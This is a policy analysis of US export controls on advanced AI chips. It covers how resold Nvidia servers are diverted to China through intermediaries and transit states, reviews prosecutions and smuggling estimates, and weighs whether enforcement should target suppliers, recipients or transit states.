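# Export Controls on Resold AI Chips: Whether to Target Suppliers, Recipients or Transit States

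## How AI chips are sold, resold and controlled

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Resale is harder to control than a direct sale from an American firm to a Chinese one, because a chip can be sold lawfully to a buyer in one country, then resold and end up in a country where nobody could have shipped it without a licence. A government that wants to prevent this has to decide whether to put pressure on the firms that sell the chips, the organisations that end up with them, or the countries in between.

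A criminal case in New York shows why it is awkward to choose between targeting suppliers, recipients and transit states. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and two associates with conspiring to send AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in its name, so on paper each order came from an ordinary customer outside China. The server maker assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its own sites in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer ever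 had a licence to export them there.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant, and prosecutors say the conspirators set out to deceive its compliance staff.

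Parties in four jurisdictions could be held responsible for those servers. The manufacturer sold them. If the prosecutors are right, customers in China now have them. Taiwan and Company-1's home country, which the prosecutors do not name, let the servers through, quite possibly without any official knowing what the shipments contained.

### From the designer to the data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units from the American company Nvidia, such as its H100 and H200. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney Nicholas Ganjei describes these two chips as far more powerful than the graphics chips in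 home computers and stresses their military uses in designing weapons, operating drones and analysing intelligence. Nvidia's annual report lists cloud companies, AI model makers and ordinary enterprises as the users of its data-centre products. Because the same hardware has both civilian and military uses, lawyers call it dual-use, and a seller can learn very little about the buyer's purpose from the order itself.

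Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), makes most of Nvidia's accelerators. Other contractors package the silicon with memory. Nvidia owns the design throughout and the finished chips until it sells them.

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its report for fiscal 2026, divides the company's buyers into direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Direct customers include distributors, server makers, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators. Nvidia gives up ownership of the chips when it sells them to a direct customer. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo buys accelerators, installs them (often eight to a machine) alongside ordinary processors and networking equipment, and owns the finished servers until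 it sells them.

That buyer may be the firm that will run the machine, or it may be a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, name three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and point out that distributors rarely sell to final customers. They sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. A chip sold this way therefore has five owners in turn: the chip's designer, the server builder, the distributor, the reseller and the data-centre operator. If the designer is Nvidia, it has dealt directly only with the server builder.

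Ownership can be complicated even at the last step. A data-centre operator may own its servers or house someone else's, and it may rent the computing to customers who never see the hardware. A creditor may also have a claim on the equipment. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, pledged computer and network equipment to a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The pledge gave the Alibaba company a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, and it was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

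AI chips can be sold to firms in one country and shipped to another, as Nvidia's accounts show. Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that buyers in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year it reported in February 2025, but that Singapore's government said only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in local data centres. Nvidia has since switched to counting revenue by where its customers have their headquarters, which attributes a large share to Taiwan. The company has to estimate where the end customers are, and it attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe.

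### Suppliers, recipients, transit states and intermediaries

A supplier is a firm that makes or first sells controlled goods, which here means chip designers, foundries, server builders and authorised distributors. A recipient is the organisation that finally holds or uses the goods, and also the country where it is based. A transit state is a country through which the goods pass, or where someone buys and resells them, on the way to the recipient. An intermediary is a private firm or broker that stands between supplier and recipient, often with an office in a transit state. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user, use or place that the authorities did not approve.

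In the prosecutors' account of the New York case, Super Micro is the supplier, Company-1 is an intermediary, Taiwan and Company-1's home country are transit states, and the buyers in China are the recipients.

The terms describe what a firm does with a particular chip, so one firm can fit two of them. Aperia, a Singapore group with a cloud business, is an example. Singapore police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 its executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Charge sheets described in Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* list 41 transactions in which two other firms then acquired 917 servers from Aperia International for more than $100 million. If the charges are right, the suppliers sold to an intermediary they believed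 was a recipient. The police say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the case is still before the courts.

Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia equipment, hosts it through subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and elsewhere, and rents out the computing. It is a recipient because it holds the chips and an intermediary because others use them, though it resells no hardware. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters and described in Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* record $13.3 billion in contracts, some involving the same Alibaba company that took the pledge from Speedmatrix. The documents do not identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China. The US government blacklisted both companies on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing and says it never diverted chips.

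### How American law follows a chip abroad

The EAR cover three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston-area man in the KEDT report, was attempting an illegal export. Prosecutors say he bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and tried to send them overseas under shipping papers that described them as adapter cards and the like. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, as when one Singapore company sells a server to another. Any of the three can need an American licence, even if every party is foreign. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods".

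US jurisdiction also covers goods that have never been in America. TSMC makes accelerators in Taiwan, and server builders can assemble them into machines and sell them without any part entering the United States. BIS reaches such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects an item made wholly abroad to American control if it is the direct product of certain American software, technology or equipment. Mondaq's law-firm commentary *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls the basic idea "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". A controlled chip remains subject to the EAR when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

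A foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority, but an arrest abroad requires an indictment and then an extradition. Suppliers are usually not liable. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, which includes having had reason to know. When a transaction has a warning sign, the seller must ask questions, and it may not avoid the answers to protect itself.

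Foreign governments have no duty to help enforce American controls. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) quotes Singapore's position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore prosecutes offences against its own laws instead, so the Aperia executives are charged mainly with defrauding the server makers and are not charged with re-exporting American chips.

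BIS can control exports by item, by destination, and by user or use. It gives sensitive items a classification number, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. An item may need a licence for one country and not for another, and the important list here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Controls on the user or use apply wherever the goods are going. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive goods subject to the EAR only with a licence, which it usually refuses. It also considers where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned firm in Kuala Lumpur could buy an H100 without an American licence, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city needed one.

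That subsidiary could, however, rent one. Remote access means using chips over a network without taking possession of them. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Renting large amounts of computing remained an open route until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 (the November 2026 rule).

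### Measuring computing power

A control on items needs a way of telling a powerful chip from a weak one. BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates from the chip's peak speed:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (length in bits of the numbers)

The formula includes the 2 because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 495 × 16 comes to 15,840, or roughly 16,000. The formula multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. On 8-bit numbers the H100 does about twice as many steps, each on numbers half as long, so its score stays the same.

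Dividing any TPP figure by 16,000 turns it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give companies from China and the other listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At eight chips to a server, that is about 94 servers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives the same figure as 750 "H100 or H200 chips". The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it the better chip for many AI tasks, and a weakness of TPP is that it does not reflect this difference. H100-equivalents are still the usual unit for comparing quantities of different chips. The research group Epoch AI uses them to add up alleged smuggling, which it puts at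 almost 300,000 by the end of 2025.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and certain chip-making equipment, and mainly targeted China. BIS (2023) explained a year later that it controls such chips because they help to develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

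In the first year of the controls, BIS saw Chinese entities using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023). The October 2023 revision extended the controls to less powerful chips and the licence requirement to many more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would presume denial of licences for China and for companies anywhere with a parent there, but presume approval for most of the newly added countries.

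In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips could go to many of the others. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS under the Trump administration told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS never enforced it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

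The Bureau of Industry and Security then loosened one part of its policy towards China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including the H200.

The November 2026 rule targets suppliers, recipients and transit states. Suppliers must investigate who owns and controls their customers, Chinese companies can no longer rent large amounts of computing abroad without a licence, and shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

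## How restricted chips reach China, and how many

In most known smuggling cases, as in the one prosecutors describe at Super Micro, a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use, and a broker then sells them to a customer in China. The first buyer may be a front with no data centre, or a real business that resells part of what it bought.

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. The larger cases are still mostly allegations, and the firmest facts come from defendants who have pleaded guilty. One is Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston-area man who sent chips abroad under false labels. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that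 neither he nor his company, Hao Global, had a licence to sell to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of the trade, puts his shipments at 1,776 H100s. In January 2026 a Chinese national living in southern California also pleaded guilty, in a case over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to Clough's *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (2026).

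### The Super Micro and Earthmade charges

By far the largest prosecution is the New York case against the Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the broker Ting-Wei Sun. Company-1's purchases from the manufacturer totalled $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a value on the shipments to China only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when, according to the Department of Justice, at least $510 million worth of servers went there, about a fifth of the total. But prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no room for the servers it was ordering and that most of them ended up in China, so Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did.

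Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved the trial of Liaw, who denies the charges, from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

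Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement* that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped Sun. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that an internal investigation ended in August 2026 without finding evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and a director until he resigned after his arrest. A grand jury has also subpoenaed the company for documents about its compliance programme.

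In October 2026 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian firm called Earthmade Computer, with one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. They allege that Lui and his associates gave server manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million and quotes an FBI official as saying the customer was the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

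In one order described in that indictment, Earthmade allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An associate allegedly later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the other servers cost the same and held eight chips each, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 H100s. The real number is uncertain because some of the other servers held older A100s. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

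Some smuggling attempts fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a case filed in March 2026, in which prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, with forged papers naming Thai users. The seller's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also fell through, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). In a Florida case, prosecutors say a sham property company sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and authorities stopped two further attempts involving newer chips.

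### Aperia and Megaspeed

The Aperia case in Singapore also concerns false statements to server makers, but the charges do not depend on where the servers went. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The newest defendant held senior posts at both firms that bought the 917 servers from Aperia International. He faces one charge for each of their 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege the firms had reason to believe the servers came from a crime. The defendant's next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

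At eight chips per server, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips. Seven months before those charges, Epoch estimated that the case involved about 10,000 H100s. Both figures are based on the assumption that the servers held Nvidia chips, and no investigator has reported finding that they reached China.

Megaspeed is the largest case in which nobody has brought charges. Suspicion began with a gap between the company's imports and the servers found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, but the gap is weaker evidence than a shipping record because the machines may be in a warehouse or on their way to a new data centre.

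Nvidia has given that explanation. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, and in December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but did not say how much. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited then denied having any Megaspeed equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

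Nvidia also says that it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, five months after the ban. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's account, did not verify the records itself. The records would be consistent with Megaspeed buying through another company, and Epoch cites reports that it bought from Aivres, an American server maker, as well as from Nvidia directly.

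Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the processors went on to China across several borders, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. The newspaper's trade data show Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, importing $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025, the same sum that Bloomberg reported for a much longer period. Indonesian police raided another subsidiary in 2026 and found racks with the processors missing. Nvidia told the newspaper it has restricted sales to Aivres too. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

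Three governments are looking into Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later, according to MeriTalk. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore's investigation continues. Malaysia is examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any hardware, and its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says there is no evidence that any left the country. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, but has not said how many it owns.

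The biggest allegation came from the technology publication The Information in late 2026. It reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify this, as Outlook India notes. The two numbers are consistent with each other, since they imply about $31,000 a chip, and Earthmade allegedly paid about $35,000 a chip with the rest of the server included. But Bloomberg traced only 136,000 processors to Megaspeed, so if the report is right, other companies must have bought many of the chips.

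### What trade records pick up

All of these cases came to light through investigators, leaks or informants. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit trade, instead searched Southeast Asian trade data and Chinese government records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found small purchases by Chinese universities.

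The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than one of Earthmade's H100 servers. The 50 shipments together were worth about half of one per cent of what Company-1 bought from Super Micro. The gap probably exists because C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it, and a smuggler who declares a server as electronic components leaves no such document. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They do show that some sellers make little effort to hide it, and they add a route through India, where the government has not confirmed any smuggling case of this kind.

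### Estimating the total from the cases

Epoch's estimate, published in April 2026, covers chips physically smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. It excludes computing that Chinese companies rented abroad. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the lawful supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch estimates the total twice, once from cases of diversion outside China and once from the resale market inside it, and combines the results.

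The diversion estimate starts with a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out attempts that failed. Epoch converts each case into H100-equivalents, and the total comes to about 282,000:

| Case | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| All others | 30,000 | 11% |

The Super Micro figure corresponds to only about 80,000 chips, because Epoch assumes that half of them were B200s, a newer and much faster Nvidia model. Two disputed cases make up nearly 90% of the list.

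Epoch then allows for allegations that may be wrong. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also cuts the whole list by about 20%, its central guess at how much of the reporting is inaccurate. The middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

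All others: 30,000

Total after the 20% cut: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled computing power that journalists or the authorities have found out about. If they have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they found. Epoch's central value is about 25%, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible (one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%). Applied to the 153,000, these rates give:

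80% detected: 153,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 191,000

25% detected: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

10% detected: 153,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1,530,000

Epoch's simulation, which draws every input at random from its range many thousands of times, gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can account for almost the whole width of that interval. Whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China changes the total much less. At a 25% detection rate, the total is about 790,000 if all of them did and about 435,000 if none did.

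Epoch cannot measure the detection rate, so it bases its 25% figure partly on research into other offences, where investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It argues that detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable for cases like Super Micro, where one investigation uncovered two years of orders, but weaker for a broker who handles a few dozen chips at a time and has no American supplier keeping records. Epoch's list would also miss investigations that are not yet public. BIS, for example, put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

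### Estimating the total from the market in China

The resale estimate starts with sellers, who can advertise because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

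Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, moving anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. The middle of those ranges, in proportional terms, is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without using this market. Epoch assumes that about 82% of the chips pass through it, which raises the estimate from 120,000 to about 146,000.

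The calculation for 2025 is less certain because fewer journalists reported on the number of sellers, so Epoch widens its range for that number to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States briefly stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in those months. The resale estimate for both years together has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end comes from multiplying two very uncertain numbers. Both are based on what sellers told reporters, and a shop that claims to have restricted chips may not have any.

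Epoch then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because the indictments contain quantities. The result is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate, partly because averaging tends to cancel out errors. But errors cancel only to the extent that they are unrelated, and some brokers appear in both of Epoch's lists of cases.

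The central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. Epoch estimates that the 300,000 or so H100-equivalents publicly alleged to have been smuggled equal a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts that legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. Adding the central estimate to that supply would make the smuggled share 35% of China's total. The share would be about 19% if 290,000 were smuggled and 57% if 1.6 million were.

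### Other estimates, and the allegations since

Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap heavily with Epoch's. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, carried that work forward to 2025. Epoch gives the results in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

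| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch thinks about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes about half were B200s or the newer B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk combined.

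This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS one, and Epoch took its method for the resale side from CNAS, including the number of sellers and the volume per seller in 2024. Only the diversion-side estimate is a separate check, and its similar result depends on an assumed detection rate.

All three estimates are older than the Earthmade charges and the report of 240,000 smuggled chips. Earthmade's chips, about 8,500 of them, would add only 3% to Epoch's list. If none of the 240,000 were already on the list, the publicly alleged total would rise from 282,000 to about 520,000. If they included all the Megaspeed chips on the list, it would rise to about 410,000. These totals would be 62% to 79% of Epoch's central estimate, which would mean either that the authorities and the press have now found most of the smuggling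 or that the estimate is too low. Nobody can tell which until someone confirms the report, and some of the chips may have moved in 2026, after the period that Epoch covers.

### Where the diversion began

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the diversion began with the supplier's own staff. A director and a sales manager allegedly arranged the orders and helped deceive their employer's compliance team with false records and dummy servers for inspectors. A supplier that checks only its customers would have trouble catching this, because its own employees were vouching for the customer.

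In more of the cases, an outsider deceived the supplier. Aperia's executives allegedly posed as the final users, and Earthmade allegedly passed false documents to manufacturers. The failed Thai orders also belong here, and they show that a supplier's checks can work, since a compliance department turned down a $170 million sale.

Megaspeed is a working cloud company with data centres. It was an official Nvidia partner and has not been publicly charged with lying to a supplier. If its missing chips did go to China, an intermediary may have diverted them after the supplier sold them lawfully.

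Schemes most often start with a deceived supplier, but these account for only a small part of the computing power on Epoch's list. The Super Micro staff and Megaspeed make up 89% of the alleged total. That share may reflect which schemes investigators can uncover as much as how the smugglers operate. American prosecutors can subpoena an American company's emails and arrest its executives, so schemes with someone inside a US supplier are the most likely to reach a court. Prosecutors have much less to work with when a reseller is in Southeast Asia and has no American employees. Megaspeed came to public attention mainly because journalists compared import records with an inventory count.

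## The case for targeting suppliers

A handful of firms design, make and distribute most AI chips before they reach the many small resellers. A government with few inspectors can therefore watch the suppliers much more closely than the resellers.

The United States has few inspectors. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham, an analyst at a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on enforcing export controls at $122 million for 2025. That is less than a twentieth of what Company-1 spent on Super Micro's servers. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would be too little. They think the most workable checks are those that private firms help carry out.

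Suppliers are also within reach of American law. Nvidia, Super Micro and Dell are American companies, and the foreign direct product rule covers the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Suppliers profit from every chip they sell, including the ones that smugglers later divert.

### Who can stop a diversion most cheaply

The theory behind this case comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, whether or not that party was morally to blame. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

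Diversion fits this theory because the harm, such as a weapon designed with a smuggled chip, falls on people outside the sale. Prevention may also cost little compared with the sale. Earthmade allegedly used false papers to buy 27 servers for $7.6 million. A $20,000 visit by the manufacturer to the data centre that was supposed to receive them would have added less than 0.3% to the price. The manufacturer could also have made the visit a condition of the sale, whereas a BIS officer normally needs the host government's cooperation to make one.

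The cheapest cost avoider is not always the same supplier, though. The server builder usually knows the first buyer best. Nvidia may never deal with that buyer, but it decides which server builders get chips. Once a distributor has sold a server to a reseller, the reseller may be the only firm that knows the server's destination.

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman, another American legal scholar, considered when the law should penalise a gatekeeper for failing to refuse a wrongdoer. A gatekeeper is a firm that does nothing wrong itself but whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs, such as the accountant who must sign off a company's books before it can sell shares. Kraakman thought such penalties worthwhile when four conditions hold: ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to refuse, wrongdoers cannot switch to a more willing gatekeeper,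 and the gatekeeper can detect the wrongdoing at reasonable cost.

AI chips clearly meet the first two conditions. Many resellers are beyond the reach of American police, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Suppliers lose a sale whenever they refuse a customer. The condition that buyers cannot turn to a more willing gatekeeper is harder to meet. Megaspeed, for example, appears to have kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. A buyer turned away by one server builder can try another, but all new Nvidia chips come from Nvidia. This is a reason to put the heaviest obligations on the chip designer, although the server builder is better placed to check the customer.

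### What a seller has to know

American law now requires less of suppliers than either theory would. BIS can fine a firm that ships a controlled chip directly to China without a licence, even if the firm made an honest mistake. If someone else later diverts a chip the firm sold, the firm is liable only if it had knowledge of the plan.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a firm ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. A server builder is therefore liable if its staff read a customer's email that mentions a buyer in Shanghai. It is also liable if they suspected the email mentioned such a buyer and deliberately left it unopened, which BIS calls "self-blinding". The firm is not liable if it asked sensible questions and the customer lied convincingly.

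BIS publishes a list of red flags, warning signs that require a seller to ask questions. Several appear in the case of ALX Solutions, a Californian company. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with using it to send chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. It allegedly named freight companies as the final users, sold to firms with no equipment for running the chips, and took payment from businesses in China and Hong Kong that appeared nowhere in the orders. In May 2025 BIS also advised sellers to check whether a data centre has the power, cooling and floor space for what it is buying.

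A seller that sees a red flag must resolve it before shipping. If it cannot, BIS expects it to ask for advice or apply for a licence. This can work well on a first sale. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had no room for the servers it ordered, and a supplier could have found that out by asking an independent engineer to inspect the site.

After the first resale, the original seller has no contract with the new buyer and sees none of its payments or documents, so it rarely learns of red flags. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to follow chips through foreign companies' records unless those companies' governments cooperate. They conclude that checks on export documents are mainly useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

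This gives suppliers an incentive to sell through distributors, because a firm that does so learns less about the final users than one that sells to them directly, and is therefore liable for less. The ban on self-blinding prohibits a firm from ignoring information it receives, but does not require it to sell in a way that would give it that information.

### The foundry rule

BIS first moved away from this approach with foundries. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

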